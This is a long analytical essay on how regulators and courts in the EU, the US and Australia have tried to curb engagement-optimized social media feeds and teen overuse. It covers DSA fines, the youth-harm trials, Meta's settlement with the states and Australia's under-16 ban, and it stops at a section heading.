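No company has yet paid a DSA fine for keeping people on a feed too long. The Commission has imposed three DSA fines, worth €870 million in total. It fined X first, then the Chinese shopping sites Temu (€200 million in May 2026) and AliExpress (€550 million in July), according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). Both of the later cases involved recommender systems, but the harm came from illegal goods, such as unsafe toys. Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* mentions Temu's failure to assess how its recommender systems could spread illegal products, and the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* describes a similar failure at AliExpress.

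The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue. For ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion of revenue in 2025, that would be about $11 billion. In The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) put Meta's maximum at $12 billion. But 6% of annual revenue is only about three weeks' worth, the same as the privacy fine that Facebook paid in 2020.

Fines so far have been far below the maximum. Temu and AliExpress were each fined a little under half a percent of their Chinese owners' annual revenue. At that rate ByteDance would pay less than $1 billion, or under two days' revenue. The Commission reduced AliExpress's fine partly because the DSA was relatively new, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). TikTok and Meta could ask for the same leniency, since no company has yet received a final decision on addictive design.

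Delay weakens the deterrent further. The rabbit-hole finding against TikTok came two years and eight months after the investigation opened. The fines against X, Temu and AliExpress came 10 to 17 months after their preliminary findings. On that schedule, TikTok would get a decision on rabbit holes between September 2027 and April 2028, roughly four years after the case began.

If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, and making its feed less absorbing there would reduce that revenue by 10%, complying would cost it 2% of its worldwide revenue a year. Waiting four years for a decision would save it 8% of one year's worldwide revenue. That is more than the maximum fine of 6% and sixteen times a fine of 0.5%, so the company would do better to wait even if it were certain to lose.

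After the decision, daily penalties of up to 5% of turnover would cost the company more than the 2% it saves by not complying. The DSA is therefore much better at ending a practice than at deterring a company from starting it, provided that the Commission is willing to use the daily penalties and the courts uphold its decisions. X challenged its fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026, so even the oldest case isn't over. X had also met the first deadline for proposing remedies, according to media reports cited in Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*.

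The 10% in this example is a guess based on tests of chronological feeds. The Commission is asking for smaller changes than a chronological feed, and some of them might cost very little. If people regretted less of their time on TikTok, they might even keep using the app for longer, as Facebook found when it sent fewer notifications.

Because of the Digital Services Act, people in the EU can turn off profiling, and TikTok Lite no longer pays them to watch. Neither change altered how any major feed ranks posts by default, so the companies have kept nearly all the engagement they had before the investigations began.

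A company that voluntarily restrains its recommender risks losing users to rivals, and a final decision against several companies could reduce that risk. VideoWeek (2026), a trade publication, pointed out after the February finding that it matters whether TikTok's rivals face similar rulings. If TikTok alone had to change, many of its users would probably move to Reels. The finding against Meta five months later makes that less likely, and in November officials said they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok". They also described the rabbit-hole case as a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, a proposed EU law that would restrict engagement ranking for children on all platforms.

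### Vague duties, uncertain evidence and American pressure

Critics on both sides complain that the DSA's duties are vague. *Press-Release Governance*, a July 2026 article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, called the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and described the announcement as easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International wants much tougher action but makes a related complaint in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026). She argues that the DSA relies on companies' own risk reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without first setting clear standards.

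The complaint that the law is too vague is more convincing about remedies than about risk assessments. TikTok didn't need a more precise law to realize that counting deleted videos doesn't measure the risks from videos it leaves up. But Meta can't know how much less "engagement-oriented" Instagram has to become, because the Commission hasn't said whether to cut the weight on viewing time by, for example, a tenth or a half. Broad duties are harder to evade, though, because engineers can work around a ban on a particular feature faster than lawmakers can amend it.

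The evidence of harm is less certain than the Commission's announcements suggest. Amnesty's researchers showed that an account posing as a child's could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in under an hour. This is good evidence of what TikTok offers someone who shows interest in such videos, but it doesn't show how many real teenagers follow the same path or whether they would have felt better with a different feed. Outsiders can't check the Commission's own results, because it keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

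The DSA's duties concern risks, so it doesn't require proof that a particular person came to harm. That answers the legal objection, but better evidence would still help in choosing a remedy, and TikTok may have some. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had withheld protections against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from this group. One of its members was Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single death can't show what the protections would have prevented, but comparing the whole group with other users could at least show whether the protections reduced repetition, a measurement Isola found missing from TikTok's risk assessment.

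The American government instead objects that the DSA censors speech and singles out American companies. After the EU fined X, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American technology platforms and the American people. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

The record gives little support to the charge that the EU singles out American companies. According to EU Law Analysis, nearly half of the companies with very large platforms or search engines under the DSA are not American. Two Chinese-owned shopping sites have received 86% of the fines by value, and the Commission's most ambitious case on ranking is against TikTok, which is also Chinese-owned. TikTok could comply in that case without removing any videos, so the case isn't an attempt to censor them.

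American pressure could nevertheless make the Commission slower or more lenient. The Commission fined X 17 months after its preliminary finding, compared with 13 months for AliExpress and 10 for Temu. But X's fine was the first under the law, so the Commission may have taken longer to prepare it.

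## The American youth-harm trials and Meta's settlement with the states

The European Commission has to show that a platform handled a risk badly, but people who sue one in American courts usually have to show that it injured someone. They also have to get around a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A jury first accepted such a claim over addictive design in March 2026. Five months later Meta agreed to pay most of the states about $12 billion, far more than it had ever paid over the design of its apps.

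### Suing over design instead of posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's posts. So a family that sues Instagram because a daughter saw posts praising starvation will normally lose. Since 2022, thousands of families, school districts and states have instead sued over the design of the apps. They argue that infinite scroll, autoplay, late-night notifications and visible like counts keep children on an app too long, whatever the posts are about.

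Ranking is the hardest feature to fit into this theory, because choosing what people see is much of what a publisher does. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, ruled that Section 230 barred product-defect claims over endless feeds, the lack of default time limits and algorithms that promote addictive use. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks, and claims that the companies had failed to warn users of the risks. A month earlier, however, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Californian cases in Los Angeles, had let a negligence claim over the apps' design go ahead. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

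Bansal (2026) explains in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that each of the two judges has more than 3,000 cases. That is too many to try, so the judges picked bellwether trials, which are test cases that go first and show the likely outcome of many similar lawsuits.

### What the companies' documents showed

The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Some of the most useful documents for the plaintiffs were about how much time people spent on Meta's apps. In the Los Angeles trial, their lawyer showed jurors a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12%. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to give its teams such goals but had stopped. The lawyer then produced a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram's average daily use to rise 15%, from 40 minutes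 in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg described these as a way for senior managers to check how the app was doing, though a team that knows its managers are checking for such a rise may treat it as a goal anyway.

According to a brief for the school districts, unsealed in November 2025, Meta's growth staff had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made teenagers' accounts private by default. Instagram did not make the change for all teenagers until 2024. Meta accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of quoting selectively, and the brief was written to argue one side of the case.

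TikTok tested a tool that reminded teenagers to stop after an hour. Average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to documents from Kentucky's lawsuit that NPR could read in 2024 because of faulty redactions. TikTok kept the tool anyway, and public trust was one measure of the tool's success.

Meta's most awkward research was Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment with the survey firm Nielsen. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and later said the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because participants knew they had quit and many had probably heard that quitting was good for them. But Meta had the expertise to run a better test.

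Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in Oakland that the company cared about how often and how long people used its products even when this harmed them, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

The plaintiff in the first bellwether trial was a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., who said she had started on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed the apps for her depression, anxiety and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial. Judge Kuhl told the jurors not to hold the remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube, responsible for the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen.

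On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, which was about nine minutes of its revenue. The verdict mattered because there were other plaintiffs, and if 6,000 cases each cost the companies $6 million, the total would be $36 billion.

That figure is far too high as a forecast, since lawyers on both sides choose test cases carefully and many of the remaining claims are weaker. The verdict could also be overturned on appeal. Kuhl refused to overturn it (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), but Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and Google said after the verdict that it would appeal too. If a higher court decides that infinite scroll is a form of publishing,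 Section 230 would defeat much of the legal theory behind the other cases.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found against Meta in New Mexico's child-safety case. The state argued that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about sexual exploitation on its apps. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million to repair the harm and limited under-18s to 90 hours of use a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The New Mexico case is separate from the $25 billion judgment over Facebook's promises to users. It is less clearly about optimization than K.G.M.'s case, because an app with a chronological feed can also fail to protect children from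 predators and mislead parents about it.

### Whether social media causes the harm

Jurors in the Los Angeles negligence case had to decide whether the companies' conduct probably contributed to one person's injuries. They did not have to decide whether social media harms teenagers in general, which researchers still disagree about. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted by Bansal, thinks causation is one of the companies' better defences because it is hard to show that a particular feature hurt a particular girl, but he also thinks the argument is difficult to make to a jury.

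The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for harm in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. Depression among American teenagers, especially girls, rose steeply in the early 2010s, just as smartphones and Instagram spread. Many other things changed in those years, so the timing is only suggestive, and the experiments and natural experiments are better evidence.

The cleanest natural experiment is Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges from 2004, which the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). After Facebook arrived at a college, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations on a combined index, compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues later ran the largest experiment, with about 35,000 adult users before the 2020 election.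 They paid a randomly chosen group to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people who stayed off for only one. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations without Facebook and by 0.041 without Instagram, and the Instagram effect came mostly from women under 25.

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 52nd. But a small average effect could still include serious harm to a few people. If 6% of users improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would be the same.

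The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed one-day breaks, which may mostly cause withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks, which more often help. The objection is reasonable, but sorting studies after seeing their results can lead a critic to find patterns that aren't there.

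Studies that follow the same children over time also conflict. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above their own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. A University of Manchester study of about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 also compared children with themselves, and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Both studies relied on children's own reports of their time online, which are often wrong.

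On this evidence, social media probably makes the average user slightly less happy and may harm some users much more. It is much less certain that social media caused the national rise in teenage depression. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not support so broad a claim.

There is even less evidence on ranking. Facebook reached most of the colleges in Braghieri's study before it had a News Feed, so an engagement-maximizing algorithm did not cause the harm to those students, which may have come from comparing themselves with their friends. Deactivation experiments take away the whole app, including messages and like counts. None of these studies can show whether teenagers would be better off with the same apps but ranking less geared to engagement, the most important comparison for judging the optimization. In January 2026 researchers in Bradford,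 England, announced a trial that would limit thousands of teenagers to an hour of social media a day. The trial may settle whether limits help, but it won't isolate the effect of ranking either.

### Why so few cases reach a jury

K.G.M.'s case is still the only individual addiction case to reach a jury verdict. In the next case, due for trial in July, TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled, and the plaintiff then dropped her claims against Meta. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all four companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second Los Angeles case, brought by two teenagers, reached jury selection in late October. Meta settled that week, and Snap settled on 2 November, the morning opening statements were due.

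The terms are confidential, so the companies' total bill is unknown. With one verdict in more than 6,000 cases, the bellwether trials have not shown either side what an ordinary claim is worth. Bansal quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who compares the bellwethers to a statistical sample from which the parties keep withdrawing. Sarah Gardner, a campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, suspects that the company also wanted to keep thousands of internal documents out of court.

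In August TikTok agreed to pay the federal government $400 million in a different kind of case, over claims that it had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and ignored requests to delete accounts (Ortutay (2026), in *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children's privacy*). The penalty was for handling data unlawfully, so it gave TikTok no reason to rank videos differently.

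### What Meta agreed to pay the states

The states' own trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first of the 29 states that had sued together in 2023. They accused Meta of building features that encourage compulsive use, misleading the public about the dangers and collecting data from children under 13. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) puts their demand at roughly $200 billion. Meta had warned in a court filing that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, close to the company's entire value, though legal experts thought that unlikely or impossible.

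Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week and before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It admitted no wrongdoing. PPC Land added up the payments listed in the agreement's exhibits:

| Payment | Guaranteed | Only if rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Ten annual installments | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
| States' legal costs | $75 million | – |
| Cambridge Analytica claims | $459 million | – |
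| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

The maximum is therefore $17.21 billion. Most of the states announced $17.1 billion, of which $12.1 billion was guaranteed. Those figures match the table without the legal costs. Meta announced about $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed. Texas probably accounts for most of the difference. It made a separate deal worth over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and Meta included Texas in its list of participants.

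Counts of the attorneys general differ because some include Texas. The agreement covers 51, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas brings the total to 52. New Mexico stayed out because it had already won in court. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that Florida chose to keep litigating and that its attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts".

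A rough test of the "peanuts" complaint is to compare the guaranteed $12.19 billion with the $200 billion that four states had sought. The guaranteed amount is about 6% of that. If Meta thought it had more than a 6% chance of losing $200 billion, settling was cheaper on average than continuing to litigate, even before counting the other states' claims. The states also had reasons to settle, since a jury might have blamed something other than Instagram, and an appeal would have taken years.

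### Two hours a day

The agreement's limits for 13- to 17-year-olds are much more specific than anything the European Commission has asked for. By late February 2027, Meta must limit teenagers to a total of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and block both apps for them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can relax these limits. Meta must also turn off most notifications overnight and during school hours, and interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and again after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day.

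Messages don't count towards the two hours, nor do videos of at least 22 minutes. PPC Land points out that the video exemption gives Meta a reason to promote longer videos to teenagers, because they are the only videos that don't use up the allowance. Meta isn't allowed to suggest a long video to someone who has just run out of time.

Under other terms, which address how teenagers compare themselves with each other, Meta will hide like counts unless a parent decides otherwise and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

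All of this depends on knowing which users are teenagers. Meta has to check the age of every user in the participating states within a year. If it licenses a commercial method, that method must not mistake more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds, or more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, for adults. If Meta uses its own methods, the maximum error rates are at first 7% and 14%, so up to one in seven of the older teenagers could escape the limits without trying to.

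An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to its staff, raw data and internal documents. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group founded by former platform staff, says the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. The public will get summaries, so parents may learn that Meta has met its targets without seeing how much less time their children spend on the apps.

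### What the agreement leaves alone

The settlement lets Meta keep infinite scroll and engagement ranking. Teenagers will be able to switch off autoplay and choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, which Meta must offer them every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. Instagram's earlier tests of hidden like counts showed how much a default matters. Meta will hide like counts by default under the agreement, but the ranked feed remains the default. Regular prompts should persuade some teenagers to switch, and a parent can impose the chronological feed, but most teenagers will probably keep the ranked one.

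The time limit doesn't change the ranking system's objective, so for two hours a day the system can still show a 14-year-old whatever is most likely to keep them watching. If anything, limiting the hours makes each one worth more to Meta, which could respond by showing more ads in it. But a time limit is much harder to get around than a vague instruction to optimize less, and it takes away most of the reward for keeping a child on the app late at night.

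The settlement may leave out ranking for legal reasons. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 protected both endless feeds and the absence of default time limits from product-defect claims, so the states might not have won changes to either in court. Meta agreed to the time limits anyway. Keller, a specialist in internet law, objects that such settlements let officials obtain rules that the First Amendment would stop them from passing as laws, and give the young people affected no way to challenge those rules.

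Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits against Meta. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, considered the agreement weaker than his state's court order, according to Fortune (2026). The agreement's time limit is stricter, however, because New Mexico's order allows 90 hours a month, which averages three hours a day but which a teenager could use up in long weekends.

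### Seventeen days of revenue, spread over ten years

Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, and made an operating profit of $12.99 billion (Meta). At that quarter's rate, the guaranteed $12.19 billion equals about 17 days of revenue or 86 days of operating profit.

The second figure overstates the burden, because Meta had already deducted a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement from that quarter's profit. Operating profit fell 37% from the year before, but without the charge it would have risen about 11%, to about $22.9 billion. The guaranteed sum would then equal 49 days of operating profit.

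Meta also has ten years to pay. Each guaranteed installment is $1.17 billion, less than two days of Meta's revenue. The charge was smaller than the full sum probably because accountants value a payment due in 2035 at less than one due now. Relative to revenue, the settlement is slightly smaller than the privacy fine Facebook paid in 2020, which equaled three weeks of revenue and was due all at once.

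Neither users nor investors seemed alarmed. Meta still had 3.64 billion daily users in September, and its shares rose after it published the quarter's results. The limits could not yet have driven users away, because adults were exempt and teenagers had not yet encountered them.

A better comparison is with what Meta earns from teenagers. Harvard researchers estimated that Instagram made about $4 billion from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2022. If the new limits cut that by a fifth, or $800 million a year, Meta would keep about $2 billion a year after paying the states their $1.17 billion and before its other costs. The Harvard estimate comes from a model, because platforms don't publish revenue by age, and it covers the whole country. But it suggests that the settlement takes roughly half of Meta's revenue from teenagers on Instagram and leaves the company with good reason to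 want them there. Meta also keeps what it earned from them between buying the app in 2012 and signing the settlement.

This penalty comes closer than any other so far to punishing a company for maximizing engagement. Part of the money was for misleading statements and for data on children under 13, and an app with a chronological feed could have been penalized for the same things. But the central accusation was that Meta had designed its apps to keep children using them, and the main remedy limits how long children can use them.

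### Paying to bind the competition

Meta's daily limit and night block last five years. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent obligations, the limits last for ten and become stricter:

| | From February 2027 | If all three rivals are bound |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across both apps | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

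Meta would then also owe the states the other $5.02 billion if its most profitable rivals pay comparable sums. Meta (2026) said that YouTube and TikTok must each match the money, and did not mention Snap. PPC Land found that the agreement names all three for the stricter limits, but requires matching payments only from companies with annual profits above $10 billion, which excludes Snap.

Meta offered $5 billion for the chance to have stricter rules imposed on itself. It explained that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another" (Meta's *Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube to Join Us in Supporting Teens* (2026)). Evidence from Meta's antitrust trial supports this, since teenagers doubled their time on Instagram when TikTok went offline in 2025. If only Meta restricts teenagers, they spend less time on its apps and much of that time goes to its rivals.

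Equal limits would also hurt Meta's rivals more than Meta. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported spending an average of 1.9 hours a day on YouTube, 1.5 on TikTok and 0.9 on Instagram. If each app were limited to an hour, a teenager with those average habits would lose up to 54 minutes of YouTube, half an hour of TikTok and no time on Instagram. YouTube would lose less if its longer videos were exempt, and Instagram would lose time from the many teenagers who use it for far more than 0.9 hours a day. Even so, a one-hour limit would hurt TikTok most in time spent, the measure on which it had beaten Meta.

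Meta does fairly well if its rivals refuse, because it keeps the $5 billion and can drop the time limit and night block after five years. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) also noted in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal could push competitors into accepting the same rules while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact.

The states now have a financial reason to pursue the other three companies. Keller calls the money a bounty and knows of no precedent for it. The 1998 tobacco settlement dealt differently with competition from companies that hadn't signed. Gioino (2026) explains in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* that manufacturers that signed paid less if they lost market share to those that hadn't. Meta's settlement instead rewards the states for bringing its rivals under the same rules. Some critics,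 quoted by Calvert, call this "regulatory capture via litigation". The criticism is partly fair, since Meta helped write the rules its competitors would have to follow. But a limit that covers every large app would also protect teenagers better than one they can avoid by opening TikTok.

Another clause discourages participating states from giving TikTok, YouTube or Snap milder terms on time limits, age checks or audits. A state that does so has to relax Meta's terms to match.

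By November 2026 one rival, TikTok, had accepted similar limits, but only in Alabama. It settled with the state on 25 September, three days before a trial was due to start over claims that its algorithm was addictive to children. Associated Press' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., interruptions at the same intervals as Meta's and the option of a non-personalized feed. Some of the wording is identical to Meta's, though Keller judges TikTok's commitments weaker overall.

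TikTok pays Alabama $116.2 million at first and a further $183.8 million if enough other states settle. The threshold is 40 other attorneys general, according to *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (Jones, 2026). The first payment is about $22 per Alabama resident, compared with about $42 per resident in Meta's guaranteed sum. With the conditional money included, TikTok's deal comes to $58 per resident and Meta's to $60. TikTok appears to have agreed to pay about as much per resident as Meta on condition that nearly all the other states settle too.

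YouTube and Snap have settled with individual plaintiffs but not with the states, so Meta's stricter limits don't yet apply anywhere, even in Alabama. A federal or state law imposing equivalent limits and age checks on Meta's rivals would also count towards the condition, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Several legislatures were already writing rules for all platforms.

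## Laws that restrict feeds or set age limits for every platform

A law can bind every platform on the same day, whereas Meta's settlement binds only Meta until its rivals accept similar terms. In principle, then, a company that obeys the law needn't fear losing users to a laxer competitor. Australia has been testing this idea since 10 December 2025, when it became the first country to ban under-16s from having social media accounts.

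### Australia's minimum age

The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep Australians under 16 from having accounts. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report by the country's online safety regulator, focuses on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox are exempt. Parents can't give permission for an account, but neither they nor their children face any penalty. Children can still view whatever a site shows without a login.

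Since March 2026 the law has applied only to platforms that recommend posts using information about the user or have certain other features, such as an endless feed. A social network could therefore avoid the age limit by removing personalised recommendations and those other features. All ten platforms were still covered by the law when eSafety checked.

To show that a platform broke the law, eSafety has to prove that the company's systems were inadequate, not just that some under-16s still have accounts. A court decides what was reasonable. The maximum fine was at first A$49.5 million. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the penalties and let eSafety demand more evidence from companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026). By November the maximum was A$99 million, or about US$69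 million (The Express Tribune, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt*, 2026), which is less than Meta's revenue for two and a half hours.

### Five million accounts, but far fewer children

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked another 310,000 by early March. Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). These figures overstate how many children left, because one child often has several accounts, including unused ones. Some companies also use a single account for several services, so their figures can include children who never opened the restricted app.

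Surveys of children are more useful. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, and will publish results until 2028. eSafety has reported these changes over the first three months:

| Share of under-16s who | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
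| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Account ownership fell by a fifth, but use fell by only a twentieth. The follow-up figure for accounts comes from a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Complaints about cyberbullying and the abuse of intimate images didn't change noticeably, as would be expected if most children were still using the same apps.

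Other surveys also found that most children stayed on the platforms. A study in the *BMJ*, described in Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*, surveyed 408 adolescents in New South Wales before the law and three months after. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using the covered platforms. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, surveyed 1,050 children aged 12 to 15. More than 60% of those who had held accounts still had access to at least one, Fortune (2026) reported.

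Two thirds of parents whose child had kept an account told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. eSafety found that at least one platform had invited children who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, though good practice is no more than five. Others asked adults who reported a child to prove they were the child's parent, for example with a lawyer's letter.

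### Why the ban may weaken

*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18. In the week before the survey, 63.8% of the banned 14- and 15-year-olds had used a platform covered by the ban, compared with 87.1% of the 16- to 18-year-olds. If the younger teenagers would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older ones, about 27% were complying (1 − 63.8/87.1). Using American teenagers of the same age as the comparison raises the estimate to 35%.

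The researchers then asked another group of teenagers how many of their peers would have to stop before they stopped too. Those under the ban said 68% on average, but believed that only 30% had stopped. Compliance can't stay at 27% if far fewer than 27% of teenagers are willing to comply when 27% of their peers do. The answers implied that the only sustainable level was about 15%. Among those who were complying, 42% said they would no longer comply if only a third of their peers did, which would reduce compliance from 27% to about 16%.

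Teenagers may be poor at predicting what they would do, so the 15% figure is very rough. Bursztyn also founded and runs a company that develops digital wellness tools, so he has an interest in one of the paper's suggestions, to limit time instead of banning accounts. But the result fits his earlier study of American students, many of whom would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok but wanted money to leave on their own. A ban could solve this problem if nearly everyone left together, but in Australia most teenagers could see that their friends hadn't left.

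### Competing to check ages badly

eSafety saw brief rises in downloads of some smaller apps but no significant movement to services outside the law. It suggests that children avoid those apps because their friends aren't there. A simpler explanation is that most children hadn't lost the apps they were already using. If enforcement improves, whole groups of friends may move at once. A YouGov survey of parents, cited by Bursztyn and colleagues, already found a substantial minority reporting moves to other platforms.

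Competition among the covered platforms is a bigger weakness. Each company decides how hard to look for children, and a child can leave a strict app for a lax one that the law also covers. Parents told eSafety that about 69% of children with accounts on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok had kept them, compared with 49% on YouTube. YouTube may have checked more carefully, or children may have made less effort to keep an account on a site they can watch without one. If Snapchat had removed every child while Instagram removed three in ten, Snapchat would have lost users to Instagram much as if it had acted voluntarily. The law gives companies equal duties, but it can't protect the most diligent one from this loss until the regulator makes the others remove children as thoroughly.

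eSafety began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of the cases by mid-2026. In November the government was still preparing a lawsuit.

Meta's revenue is growing fast and shows no sign of damage. The company takes in about $71 a year for each daily user worldwide. At that rate, the 1.5 million Australian accounts it removed would be worth about $109 million a year. That is 0.04% of Meta's revenue, too little to notice in its financial results, but more than the maximum fine of US$69 million. The estimate is crude, since Australians are worth more to advertisers than the average user, while many of the accounts were duplicates or unused. Still, a company that expected to pay one fine several years late would have little financial reason to look harder for children's accounts.

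### From the audience to the feed

An age limit reduces the number of people who see a feed but does not change the ranking objective. Companies can still choose ranking weights by how much they increase adults' use, and Australians can get the full engagement-ranked feed when they turn 16. Children who stay on a platform by claiming to be adults may lose the protections it gives teenagers.

Australia has since passed a law that also covers adults' feeds. Parliament approved it on 25 November 2026, and platforms could be fined for failing to prevent foreseeable harm (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The law lets users sue platforms and allows fines of up to 5% of global revenue (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026). For Meta, 5% would be about $10 billion, roughly 145 times the maximum fine under the age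 limit.

Australia's draft law would require platforms to ask new and existing users over 16 whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations or only the accounts they follow, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). It would also require online services, including games and chatbots, to protect under-18s from addictive features. The government has announced a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), so the choice won't become compulsory until late 2027.

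Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off by default. Instagram's tests of hidden like counts support their view, since far more people used the setting when it was the default than when they had to find it. Requiring companies to ask users should have an effect somewhere between the two, depending on how companies word the question.

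A law that lets users turn off recommendations could hurt some companies much more than others. A Facebook user who turns them off still sees posts from friends, but a TikTok user who follows few accounts may have almost nothing left to watch.

### California's and New York's addictive feeds

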